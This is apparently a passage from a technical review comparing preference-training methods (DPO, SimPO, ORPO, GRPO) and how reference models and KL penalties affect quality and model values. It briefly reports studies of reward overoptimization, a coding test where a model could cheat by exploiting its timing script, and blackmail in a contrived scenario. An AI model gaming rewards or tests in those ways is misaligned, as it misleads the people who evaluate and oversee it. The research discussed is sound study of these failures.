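Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response and γ is a target margin. Suppose the preferred response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.7, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.8. The preferred response's total log-probability is 60 lower, but its average is 0.1 higher. Because averages differ much less than totals, β has to be larger than in DPO, and Meng and colleagues recommend 2 to 2.5.

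The target margin γ delays the point at which updates weaken. The σ factor falls to one half only when the preferred response's average log-probability per token exceeds the rejected response's by γ/β. The experiments on Mistral-Base, an SFT model built on Mistral 7B, used β = 2.0 and γ = 1.6, so the required difference was 0.8. At that difference, a typical token of the preferred response is 2.2 times as probable as a typical token of the rejected one.

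With these settings, SimPO scored 21.5 on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1 for DPO. Without the target margin it scored 16.8, and without the length correction it scored 11.9, and its output became long and repetitive. Removing the reference model without correcting for length therefore did worse than DPO in both teams' experiments.

Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, interpret SimPO's target margin as a hidden reference model, one that ranks every pair in the data correctly by the same average margin, γ/β. SimPO is then DPO with a length correction and this hypothetical model as the reference. On any pair where the starting model's margin is below γ/β, it starts out behind the reference, much as in Pre-DPO, where the reference is a model that has already been trained.

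The interpretation works for datasets with one pair per prompt. When a prompt has several pairs, a constant margin can be impossible. If a model puts A ahead of B by 0.8 and B ahead of C by 0.8, it must put A ahead of C by 1.6, so it can't also give that pair a margin of 0.8.

Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds of reference by taking a weighted average of the SFT model's margin and the constant one. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three passes through the data. On AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO scored 41.9, DPO with a length correction 44.3, and the mixture with a length correction 47.5. Adjusting the learning-rate schedule raised the mixture's score to 48.5, but SimPO scored 48.4 with its own settings adjusted. The standard deviations are about 0.8, so this difference is too small to favour the mixture. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the mixture scored higher than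 SimPO, 63.4 to 60.9.

The team's complete method, RainbowPO, also weights pairs by how uncertain the model is about them. Removing the mixture lowered the score from GPT-4 by 1.1 points and raised the score from Llama by 0.7, so any benefit from mixing is small.

### ORPO and CPO add imitation

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combined SFT and preference training in one stage. Their reason was that SFT on preferred responses also makes rejected ones more probable. When they fine-tuned a small model, OPT-350M, on only the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, the log-probabilities of both kinds rose together. ORPO therefore adds a penalty to the SFT loss:

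$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}} = -\log p(y_w) - \lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)} - \log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

Here $p(y)$ is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities, which is the exponential of the average log probability SimPO uses. The term before λ is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred response. The other term compares the odds of the two responses. If $p$ is 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.25 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is 3 and the penalty is 0.29 before weighting by λ. Hong and colleagues set λ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. They start from the pretrained model, so there is no SFT model to use as a reference.

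Contrastive preference optimization (CPO), a simpler method from machine translation, removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds an SFT term, $-\lambda\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$.

Hong and colleagues' evidence that ORPO beats DPO is weak. Their best Mistral model had a win rate of 12.2% on AlpacaEval 2, against 11.0% for Zephyr, which was trained with DPO from the same base model. Each figure has a standard error of about one point. Their own DPO runs on Llama 2 produced output too poor to evaluate, although Liu and colleagues improved a Llama 2 model with DPO.

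The choice of β in DPO also affects the comparison. On the length-adjusted version of the benchmark, the Mistral ORPO model scored 14.7 on the public leaderboard, and Zephyr, trained using DPO with β at 0.1, scored 13.4. Liu and colleagues reached 16.25 with DPO in a comparable setting by lowering β to 0.01, which puts DPO ahead. They did not run ORPO, so it did not get the same tuning.

ORPO works better when SFT comes first. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared versions of ORPO on Llama 3.1 8B. The original one-stage method scored 14.8 on AlpacaEval 2. SFT followed by training on the odds-ratio term alone scored 24.1, close to DPO's 23.4 from the same SFT model. Keeping the SFT term in the second stage lowered the score to 13.4. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that adding an SFT term to length-corrected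 DPO lowered its score by 4.4 points.

Imitation may protect other abilities, though. When Meng and colleagues tested Mistral-Base on GSM8K, the school maths problems, ORPO raised its score from 28.1% to 42.2%, while DPO and SimPO lowered it to about 22%. They suggest that ORPO's SFT term explains the difference. But KTO, which has no such term, reached 38.5%, and ORPO lowered Mistral-Instruct's score from 40.5% to 36.9%.

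### Do reference-free methods beat DPO?

Meng and colleagues compared the methods from four starting models. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Starting model | DPO | CPO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base 7B | 15.1 | 9.8 | 14.7 | 21.5 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 26.8 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3-Base 8B | 18.2 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct 8B | 40.3 | 28.9 | 28.5 | 44.7 |

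SimPO outperformed DPO in every setting, but CPO and ORPO did worse than DPO, so leaving out the reference model is not an advantage in itself. Meng and colleagues also tuned SimPO more than DPO. They searched four learning rates for every method, but tried 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and only three values of β for DPO.

Raheja and Pochhi recommend SimPO as the default for most developers, partly because it avoids relying on a miscalibrated reference model. Comparisons that tuned the two methods more evenly support a weaker conclusion. For the Pre-DPO experiments, Pan and colleagues searched seven values of β for DPO, from 0.005 to 1, and 12 hyperparameter combinations for SimPO. On AlpacaEval 2, SimPO beat DPO on both base models but lost to it on both instruction-tuned ones.

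Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned every method with the same search, over at least six values of β and four learning rates. On Arena-Hard, their Llama 3.1 8B models scored 21.5 with SimPO, 20.9 with ORPO's odds-ratio term, 19.1 with IPO and 19.0 with DPO. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so the differences could be due to chance. In a summarisation task, all four methods had win rates between 90% and 92%. Whether a method used a reference model mattered less than whether its loss compared the two responses directly. Four methods that score each response separately did worse on Arena-Hard, at 13.5 to 17.3.

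The reference model seemed to help when the starting model had little SFT. With only 1% to 5% of the usual SFT data, DPO and IPO did better than the reference-free methods. This runs against Meng and colleagues' suggestion that a strict constraint is least useful when the reference model is weak.

DPO slightly outperformed SimPO in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a study of training on responses from weak models. The study used the same data and the same 8-billion-parameter SFT model for both methods, and searched four pairs of β and γ and four learning rates for SimPO. Over 11 benchmarks, SimPO averaged 62.4 and DPO 63.4. Most of the gap came from AlpacaEval 2, where SimPO scored 28.4 and DPO 36.1.

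The largest comparison shows how much SimPO depends on its settings. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with DPO and 19 alternatives, running each five times. None was significantly better than DPO, which solved 49.8% of the test problems. Only SimPO was significantly worse, at 38.2%.

But Li set SimPO's β to 0.1 and γ to 0.5. With those settings, the preferred response's average log-probability per token has to lead by 5, which would make its typical token about 150 times as probable as the rejected one's. The required lead was never above 0.8 in Meng and colleagues' experiments. Because the target is so high, the updates barely weaken as the preferred response pulls ahead, so the training is close to the unweighted version that broke down for Rafailov and colleagues. Li's result is therefore evidence against those settings more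 than against SimPO. With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO scored highest, with 85.8% against DPO's 83.9%, partly because its answers were better formatted.

Because β and γ are hard to set, *ξ-DPO* (2026) replaces them with a single threshold, calculated from a quantile of the prior distribution of reward gaps.

A more certain benefit of dropping the reference model is that training takes less time and memory. Meng and colleagues measured about 20% less running time and 10% less memory use than with a standard DPO implementation. Developers can also get the memory saving with DPO by running the reference model over the data separately.

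### What keeps the policy near its start

SimPO does not penalize divergence from the SFT model, yet Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the trained model and the SFT model stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, a varied dataset and the ability of large language models to learn new material without forgetting the old. They started training from the SFT model and made one pass through the data, with learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 1 × 10⁻⁶.

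A short training run and a low learning rate limit how far the policy moves from its starting point, but nothing in the loss pulls it back. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that SimPO, which uses no reference model, could in principle reach a low loss while the model's output degenerates, although they did not see this with proper tuning.

The loss also limits how far the policy moves, because updates on a pair fade once the policy has passed the target margin, γ. Raising γ delays this. In Meng and colleagues' tests, raising γ kept improving the ranking of held-out pairs, but response quality rose and then fell. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the preferred responses. An SFT term counteracts that decline, but it pulls the policy towards the preferred responses in the dataset rather than towards the starting model.

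When training stops also matters. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, SimPO scored 48.0 after one pass through the data and 48.4 after three, while DPO rose from 38.0 to 43.7. Perhaps the reference model helps DPO benefit from longer training. But the researchers retuned both methods for the longer runs, so the extra passes may not account for all of DPO's gain.

### Without a reference in online training

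Stored pairs also limit training, because the loss compares only responses already collected and labelled. In online training, the policy can produce text unlike anything the reward model was trained on. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether an entropy bonus could replace the KL penalty in online training.

They first derive SimPO from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus, building on Liu and colleagues' proof, but the derivation produces only the DPO loss without a reference model. As they acknowledge, the length correction and target margin are practical additions, so the theory does not explain the two parts that most affect SimPO's scores.

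For the experiments, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using a learned reward model to score the summaries. They divided the entropy bonus by response length because otherwise the policy could increase the bonus by writing more.

The 1B and 6.9B models quickly overoptimized with the entropy bonus, exploiting errors in the reward model, at a learning rate of 0.000001, where training with a KL penalty worked well. Both were stable at a tenth of that rate. The 1B model then beat the SFT model, but it did about as well without the entropy bonus, so the improvement came from the low learning rate. The 2.8B model overoptimized at every bonus strength tested, even at a twentieth of the original rate, and never beat its SFT model.

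The entropy bonus is a poor substitute for the KL penalty because it doesn't measure how unlikely the text is under the reference model. Suppose a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −2 per token under the policy and −4 under the reference model. The KL penalty subtracts 200β from its reward, while the entropy bonus adds 2β. If the policy moves to stranger text that averages −6 under the reference model but still −2 under the policy, the penalty doubles to 400β and the bonus stays the same, so only the penalty discourages this drift.

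Çağatan and Akgün also reversed the sign, penalising entropy instead of rewarding it. This prevented overoptimization at the higher learning rate in the 1B model but not in the 2.8B model. They ran each configuration only once, so the odd result that the middle-sized model was the least stable may be due to chance. The contrast with the KL penalty is more convincing because it was large and consistent.

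They suggest that SimPO succeeds offline because its fixed margin can replace the reference margin, which varied little during a DPO run with the 1B model. But they plotted averages over batches, which hide the variation between pairs. Yang and colleagues measured that variation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found it very large. A constant margin could not reproduce it, but SimPO's results suggest that training can succeed without it.

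### When a program checks the answers

The KL penalty guards against a reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. When a program instead scores the output by comparing its final answer with the known one, the main reason to stay close to the starting model no longer applies, because the program is just as reliable on solutions that model would never have written.

The penalty can also hold back progress on the hardest problems. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when β is 0.1. A problem that the reference model solves once in 100 attempts then has a 99.6% success rate, but one that it solves once in a million attempts has a success rate of only 2.2%. Without the penalty, the best policy solves both every time. A policy that always answers an equation correctly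 is better for it, but with human preferences there may be nothing more to learn than that 75% of people prefer one response, and a policy that always gives that response may be a worse model.

Li trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without a KL penalty, using a version of GRPO with four attempts per problem. The model's GSM8K score rose from 31.2% to 58.0%, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO. Its average on three general reasoning benchmarks hardly changed, from 59.3% to 59.5%. The final stage of Olmo 3's training was also stable without the penalty.

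However, accurate rewards do not guarantee stable training. Another variant of GRPO in Li's study, also without a penalty, ended with a score of 5.2%. It limited each token's change in probability in a different way, and the limit cut off most of its updates. A checker that tests only the final answer also has gaps, because it gives full marks to a lucky guess and does not measure whether a person could follow the reasoning.

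The penalty also preserves variety. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference model's probability of each correct solution to a problem by the same factor, so it keeps the reference model's mix of correct solutions. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes the same correct solution gets as much reward as one that writes ten different ones. Losing this variety may matter later in training, when harder problems require different approaches.

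Even without a KL penalty, GRPO has a reference point: it compares each response's score with the average score of the policy's current attempts at the same problem. If three of four attempts are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct one counts as a gain of 0.25 and the wrong one as a loss of 0.75, before any rescaling. If all four are correct, none counts as a gain and the problem has no effect on that update. This reference point rises as the policy improves, whereas with a fixed reference model, correct answers would still count as gains long after the policy had learned to solve the problem.

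## Do a model's values stay where the reference model put them?

With ordinary preference data, a model's positions on contested questions mostly stay near where SFT left them. The reference model may be one reason, but the evidence for this is weak. Ordinary preference pairs carry little information about values, and a method with no reference model can also leave values in place. The reference model is also usually a copy of the starting weights, and no published experiment on values seems to have separated the effects of the two.

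### Scoring a model's stance on 550 questions

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak et al., 2025) measured language models' positions over the course of SFT and preference training. It used 550 value-laden questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, selected from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries. One of the questions is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

The model answers each question five times. GPT-4o then classifies each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral, and the researchers average the probability it gives each label. Two of them checked 100 classifications by hand and agreed with 92%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged 25,000 answers and chose the same label 93% of the time. Value drift is the change in a stance's average probability over a stage of training, so a drift of 0.10 means that roughly ten more answers in a hundred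 take that stance. The measure is coarse because it counts opposing immigration for economic reasons the same as opposing it for cultural reasons.

Pretrained versions of Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion) each went through SFT on one of two datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca consists of instructions and answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers by 0.38, with most of the change in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the WildChat models learned neutrality from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. Two reference models built from the same pretrained network can therefore express quite different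 positions before preference training begins.

### Small changes from ordinary preference data

The next stage was preference training with PPO, DPO or SimPO. The table shows how the supportive and opposing shares changed after training on UltraFeedback.

| Topic | PPO: support / oppose | DPO: support / oppose | SimPO: support / oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 / +0.01 | +0.07 / +0.06 | +0.11 / 0.00 |
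| Immigration | +0.11 / 0.00 | +0.02 / +0.10 | +0.18 / −0.01 |
| Climate change action | +0.20 / −0.01 | +0.01 / +0.10 | +0.27 / −0.03 |

Bhatia and colleagues call these drifts minimal and report similar results with HH-RLHF. That description fits abortion better than climate change, where SimPO moved more than a quarter of the probability towards support.

They attribute the small drifts to a small *value gap*. In these datasets the preferred and rejected responses mostly take the same stance and differ in style or tone. The formula for the best policy shows why this matters. If we group all the responses to a prompt by their stance $s$ and add up the probabilities in each group, the share of each stance under the best policy is

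$$P^*(s\mid x) = \frac{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(s\mid x)}{Z(x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\middle|\,s\right]$$

The average on the right is over the reference model's responses with that stance. If the mix of good and bad responses is the same for every stance, this average is too, and the shares don't change however small β is. The trained model would keep the reference model's positions even if the KL penalty were too weak to preserve anything else. So we can infer little about the strength of the reference model's influence from values that stay stable after ordinary preference training.

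### Training on the stance itself

Bhatia and colleagues built a synthetic dataset to test the methods on data with a real value gap. They picked 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write two responses to each, one supporting the value in question and one opposing it. The supporting response is always preferred in one version of the dataset and always rejected in the other.

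The main example is immigration, using the 3-billion-parameter Llama after SFT on WildChat. PPO hardly changed the model's support, which moved by 0.00 when the data favoured support and by −0.02 when the data favoured opposition. When the data favoured support, DPO raised it by 0.53 and SimPO by 0.15.

For DPO on data favouring opposition to immigration, the main text gives a change in *support* of 0.46, which would mean the training made the model more supportive. The detailed results show this is a labelling error. The opposing share rose by 0.46, the neutral share fell by 0.40 and support fell by 0.06.

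Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the SFT model already leans towards and moves it only partway towards other stances. The published results for all 11 topics support this for one of the two smaller models but not the other. The table shows the average change in whichever stance the data favoured, for both models after SFT on WildChat.

| Model and method | Data favour support | Data favour opposition |
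|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, PPO | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3B, DPO | +0.42 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3B, SimPO | +0.17 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 4B, PPO | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| Qwen 4B, DPO | +0.44 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 4B, SimPO | +0.15 | 0.00 |

DPO moved Qwen about half as far towards opposition as towards support, but it moved Llama slightly further towards opposition than towards support. On abortion, Llama's opposing share rose by 0.90, so opposition must have become its dominant stance. The averages include the death penalty and racism, on which the SFT model may have leaned towards opposition from the start. Without those two topics, Llama's average shifts in the two directions are about equal, at 0.48 and 0.49, so there is still no sign that it shifted only partially towards opposition.

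### Two explanations that don't fit the loss

The shift may be partial because a stance that starts with a lower share also ends with a lower share after the same gain in margin. Multiplying a stance's odds by 20 raises its share from 20% to 83%, but from 2% to only 29%. This is simpler than the explanation offered, which is that DPO's gradient is strongest when the SFT model already gives the preferred response a high probability. But DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, because the policy is then a copy of the reference model.

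Bhatia and colleagues also describe the effect of β in DPO backwards. They write that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model in PPO, but that a smaller β does so in DPO. But they print the standard DPO loss, in which a larger β keeps the policy closer at the optimum. Their appendix describes runs with different values of β without stating the direction of the effect, so its text doesn't resolve the contradiction. A smaller β could reduce drift in a short run, because β also multiplies the gradient, but only by making the policy learn more slowly.

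### How much of this is the reference model?

SimPO's loss has no reference model, yet on the synthetic data SimPO moved the model's values less than DPO did. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the reference model held values in place. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 20 times higher for DPO (0.00001) than for SimPO and PPO (0.0000005). The model's stances also took longer to settle under SimPO. When Llama was trained on data favouring support, its stances on abortion, climate change and work came close to their highest level of support only after 90% of training with SimPO, compared with 45% to 56% with DPO. With a higher learning rate or more steps, SimPO might have moved values as far as DPO did.

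Bhatia and colleagues suspected that SimPO's target margin, γ, kept its drifts small, but when they varied γ the drifts stayed largely the same.

Comparing SimPO runs with identical settings rules out learning rate as an explanation. In Llama, SimPO raised support by 0.17 when the data favoured support, but raised opposition by only 0.01 when the data favoured opposition. Qwen showed the same asymmetry. SimPO has no reference model that could have caused this, and its loss, if anything, gives more weight to pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. The most likely cause is the starting weights. A model that rarely writes opposing answers may need many more updates before it writes them in free conversation, even while its margins on the training pairs improve.

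The KL penalty is probably too weak to explain PPO's near-zero drifts on its own, although Bhatia and colleagues attribute them to it. They saw larger drifts with a smaller β, so the penalty probably has some effect, but their standard runs used a β of only 0.05. Suppose the SFT model opposes immigration in 2% of its answers and training raises this to 50%, without changing how it writes either kind of answer. The KL divergence would be 1.27, and the penalty about 0.06. If the reward model favoured opposing answers as strongly as a 75% majority of raters would, the average reward would rise by about 0.53. That gain far exceeds the penalty, so PPO probably stopped well short of its optimum, or its reward model learned the stance poorly.

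Results from the other SFT dataset support the same conclusion. When the preference data favoured opposition to immigration, the published tables show that PPO raised opposition by an average of 0.36 in models that started from Alpaca, while support fell by 0.35. The KL penalty was the same as before, so it can't by itself explain why the WildChat models stayed put. However, the tables list exactly the same drifts for Llama and Qwen, which two separately trained models would not produce, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

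### Reward models keep their values without a reference

Reward models are a cleaner test of how the starting weights affect a model's values, because their training loss has no reference model. If a reward model keeps the values of the language model it was initialized from, the reference term can't be the cause.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. To turn the scores into a measure of values, they used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into *agency* (individual goals, such as success and freedom)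 and *communion* (relationships, such as love and family).

Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.7 and 2.3. In one pair trained by the same developer on the same preferences, the highest-scoring answers were variations of "Love" for the Gemma model and "Freedom" for the Llama model.

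Christian and colleagues traced the difference back to the underlying chat models, and from there to the pretrained models. They did this partly by treating the log of the ratio of two models' probabilities as a reward, the same construction as DPO's implied reward. With Gemma as the reference model and Llama in place of the policy, this reward measures which words Llama favours more than Gemma does. The raw ratio gives extreme values to junk tokens that neither model would produce, so they weighted it by the average of the two probabilities. For the pair of small chat models, "Freedom" then ranked first and "Love" second to last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma chat models they compared, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

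They then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset, Gemma's scores for agency words such as "choice" rose, as did Llama's for communion words such as "families". The gap between the two models narrowed only during the first third of training and never closed. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from another dataset, the gap was smaller with more data, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 preferences.

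That figure doesn't hold for all models. Reward models built on Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more than Gemma's, still differed from those built on Gemma and Llama after 100,000 preferences. A striking gap remained between two publicly released reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, after more than 630,000. Their training included an extra term that preserves the network's ability to generate text, which may have preserved its values as well. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with LoRA, a method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so full training might have closed the gap sooner. One-word answers are also a narrow measure of values, although earlier work with multi-token answers found similar patterns.

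In RLHF, a pretrained network's biases can reach the final model through the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near the reference model, and through the reward model, whose own biases affect how it scores the policy's responses. If developers build the reward model and the policy from the same network, both may favour the same answers. Replacing the KL penalty with one that avoids preference collapse would not remove the reward model's biases.

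### Where Gemini and Olmo got theirs

A comparison at much larger scale also points to SFT. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a 2026 Alignment Forum post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that received only Gemini's usual SFT after pretraining. The production models had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning.

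The tests covered simulated ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and a coding task in which the model could cheat by exploiting the script that timed its program. The team also ran the SFT-only and production models on 50,000 anonymised user prompts and had automated judges look for unwanted behaviour. The team was surprised that the two kinds of model behaved very similarly in all the tests. They warn that other model families, or later versions of Gemini, may differ.

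The post doesn't explain why the later stages changed so little. A KL penalty could have kept the model close to the reference model, or the rewards in those stages may have had little to do with these behaviours, as with the value gap in UltraFeedback. The result also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, since the production models share both with the SFT-only models.

Editing the SFT data may not be an easy way for developers to choose a model's values. Google DeepMind's post *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. The traits it analyses include negative emotion and blackmail in a contrived scenario.

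Preference training changed the values of the open model Olmo 3. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter chat version taken after pretraining, two rounds of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The test uses 43,960 requests, each of which implicitly sets two of 265 values against each other. A language model judges how far each answer favours each value, and a Bradley-Terry model turns those judgments into a ranking of the values.

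The ranking changed substantially in the second round of SFT and again in DPO, but very little in reinforcement learning, where a program checked the answers. SFT moved safety-related values up and DPO moved them back down, so the final model did not put much weight on safety. Many of these values rise and fall with the model's tendency to refuse requests, so the shift may be more a broad change in willingness to comply than a change in many separate values.

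Olmo's developers did not design the DPO data to change the model's values, so a value gap can arise by accident. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a short paper on the same work, Sun, Conmy and Engels predicted the changes without training on the DPO data, by comparing the model's internal activations on the preferred and rejected responses. The order of changes they predicted had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual order. In *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, further tests showed that DPO changed values more when training ran longer and when the data reinforced values the model already had.

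The Olmo results may also differ from the Llama and Qwen results because of differences in measurement. A ranking of 265 values can change a lot while the balance of answers on immigration hardly changes. Still, the Olmo results show that including a reference model in the loss does not guarantee stable values.

### Crossing the starting model with the reference

To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the reference, an experiment would need two SFT models with different values, each used in both roles. Of the four combinations, two would use the same model as starting point and reference, and two would use different models. All four would use the same preference data, β, learning rate and number of updates, and the same test of values at the end.

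In the earlier example, one SFT model gives response A 10% of the time and the other gives it 90%, 75% of raters prefer A, and β is 1.

| Starting model gives A | Reference model gives A | Before training | At the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| 10% | 90% | 10% | 96% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 96% |

Of the starting model and the reference, only the reference affects the result at the optimum. In the third row, training makes A much rarer even though most raters prefer it. After very few updates, only the starting model has an effect, and real training stops somewhere between these extremes. The effect of the reference could be measured by averaging the difference between the two references over both starting models. The effect of the starting model could be measured the same way, by averaging over both references. Testing at several points during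 training would show whether the reference ever comes to have the larger effect.

Running the design at several values of β would test the result, because the reference model's effect should shrink as β falls. Adding SimPO runs from each starting point would show what happens without a reference model. In RLHF, the reward model would have to stay the same across all four runs, because biases it inherited could otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the reference model. Both SFT models should come from the same pretrained network so that their probabilities are on a similar scale. The WildChat and Alpaca versions of one of Bhatia and colleagues' models would be a suitable pair.

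Most existing experiments change only the reference or only the starting model, or change both together. Liu et al. and Pan et al. changed only the reference, and both teams measured response quality, not values. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares DPO from a pretrained Llama with DPO from an SFT version, training the models to be more or less repetitive or sycophantic. In each run the reference is a copy of the starting model, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

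The nearest published design is in *sDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024). *sDPO* trains two SFT versions of Mistral 7B separately with each of three references: the starting model itself, the 70-billion-parameter model SOLAR, and a 7-billion-parameter Intel model that had already been through DPO. The last two references are the same for both starting models, so those four runs form a two-by-two comparison. The scores are averages over four standard benchmarks.

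| Starting model | SOLAR as reference | Intel's model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-OpenOrca | 67.86 | 70.13 |
| OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B | 68.90 | 69.72 |

Changing the reference from SOLAR to Intel's model raised the score by an average of 1.5 points, while changing the starting model shifted it by an average of 0.3. The two starting models had scored almost the same before DPO (65.84 and 66.10), so this was a weak test of whether the starting model matters. The benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, not positions on contested questions, and neither SFT model served as the other's reference.

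Kim and colleagues separated the two roles again by starting the second step of their method from the original SFT model while using the first step's result as the reference. The loss began much higher than when the same model filled both roles, so they kept the roles together to keep training stable. They compared only the loss curves, not how the resulting models behaved.

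## When is the reference model's pull a bias, and when is it a safeguard?

The pull towards the reference model is a safeguard when that model contains information the reward lacks, and a bias when it reflects only how developers happened to choose the SFT data. Staying close to the reference model protects a policy from errors in a learned reward, though stopping training early seems to protect it about as well. In theory, there are also two ways a policy could stay close and still behave badly.

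### The reference model as a prior

The best policy under the KL penalty has the form of a Bayesian posterior, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) argues that this explains why the penalty works. On this view, RLHF is variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching a manageable set of distributions for the closest one.

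On this reading, deciding what a model should do is separate from training it to do it. A developer who wants a chatbot that never swears can take the reference model's distribution, set the probability of every response containing a swear word to zero, and scale up the rest by the same factor. Korbak and colleagues add that some methods approximate such targets without reinforcement learning and do about as well as RLHF, while reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates. They conclude that RLHF works because it approaches a sensible target distribution, and that reward maximisation contributes little to its success.

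In this version of Bayes' rule, $e^{r/\beta}$ takes the place of the likelihood, but it is not the probability of any observation. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) calls it a pseudo-likelihood. In an ordinary Bayesian update, the prior matters less as evidence accumulates. Suppose the prior odds that A is the better response are 1 to 9, and each rater independently picks the better one 75% of the time. Twenty votes that split 15 to 5 for A multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, about 59,000, bringing them to about 6,600 to 1 in A's favor. Under the KL penalty with β at 1, a 75% majority multiplies the odds by 3 whether 20 people voted or 20,000. Setting β to 0.1 gives that majority the weight of ten net votes, but the formula does not tie β to the number of votes. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on such settings.

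A posterior also differs from a policy in that it describes belief rather than behaviour. Korbak and colleagues grant that someone who wants a translation or summary may care only about the best one, but argue that a full distribution is still useful because it shows how uncertain the model is.

### How quality falls as a policy chases the reward

The more practical argument for the pull is that learned rewards contain errors. Measuring the damage with human raters would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy while tracking the policy's gold score.

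The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

Best-of-$n$ samples $n$ responses from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the method and on the proxy. If the formulas hold at large enough divergences, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at four times the divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times the divergence of its own. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to $n$ = 60,000.

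Larger proxy reward models and more training data gave higher gold scores and a slower decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving to text unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to favor longer answers will keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

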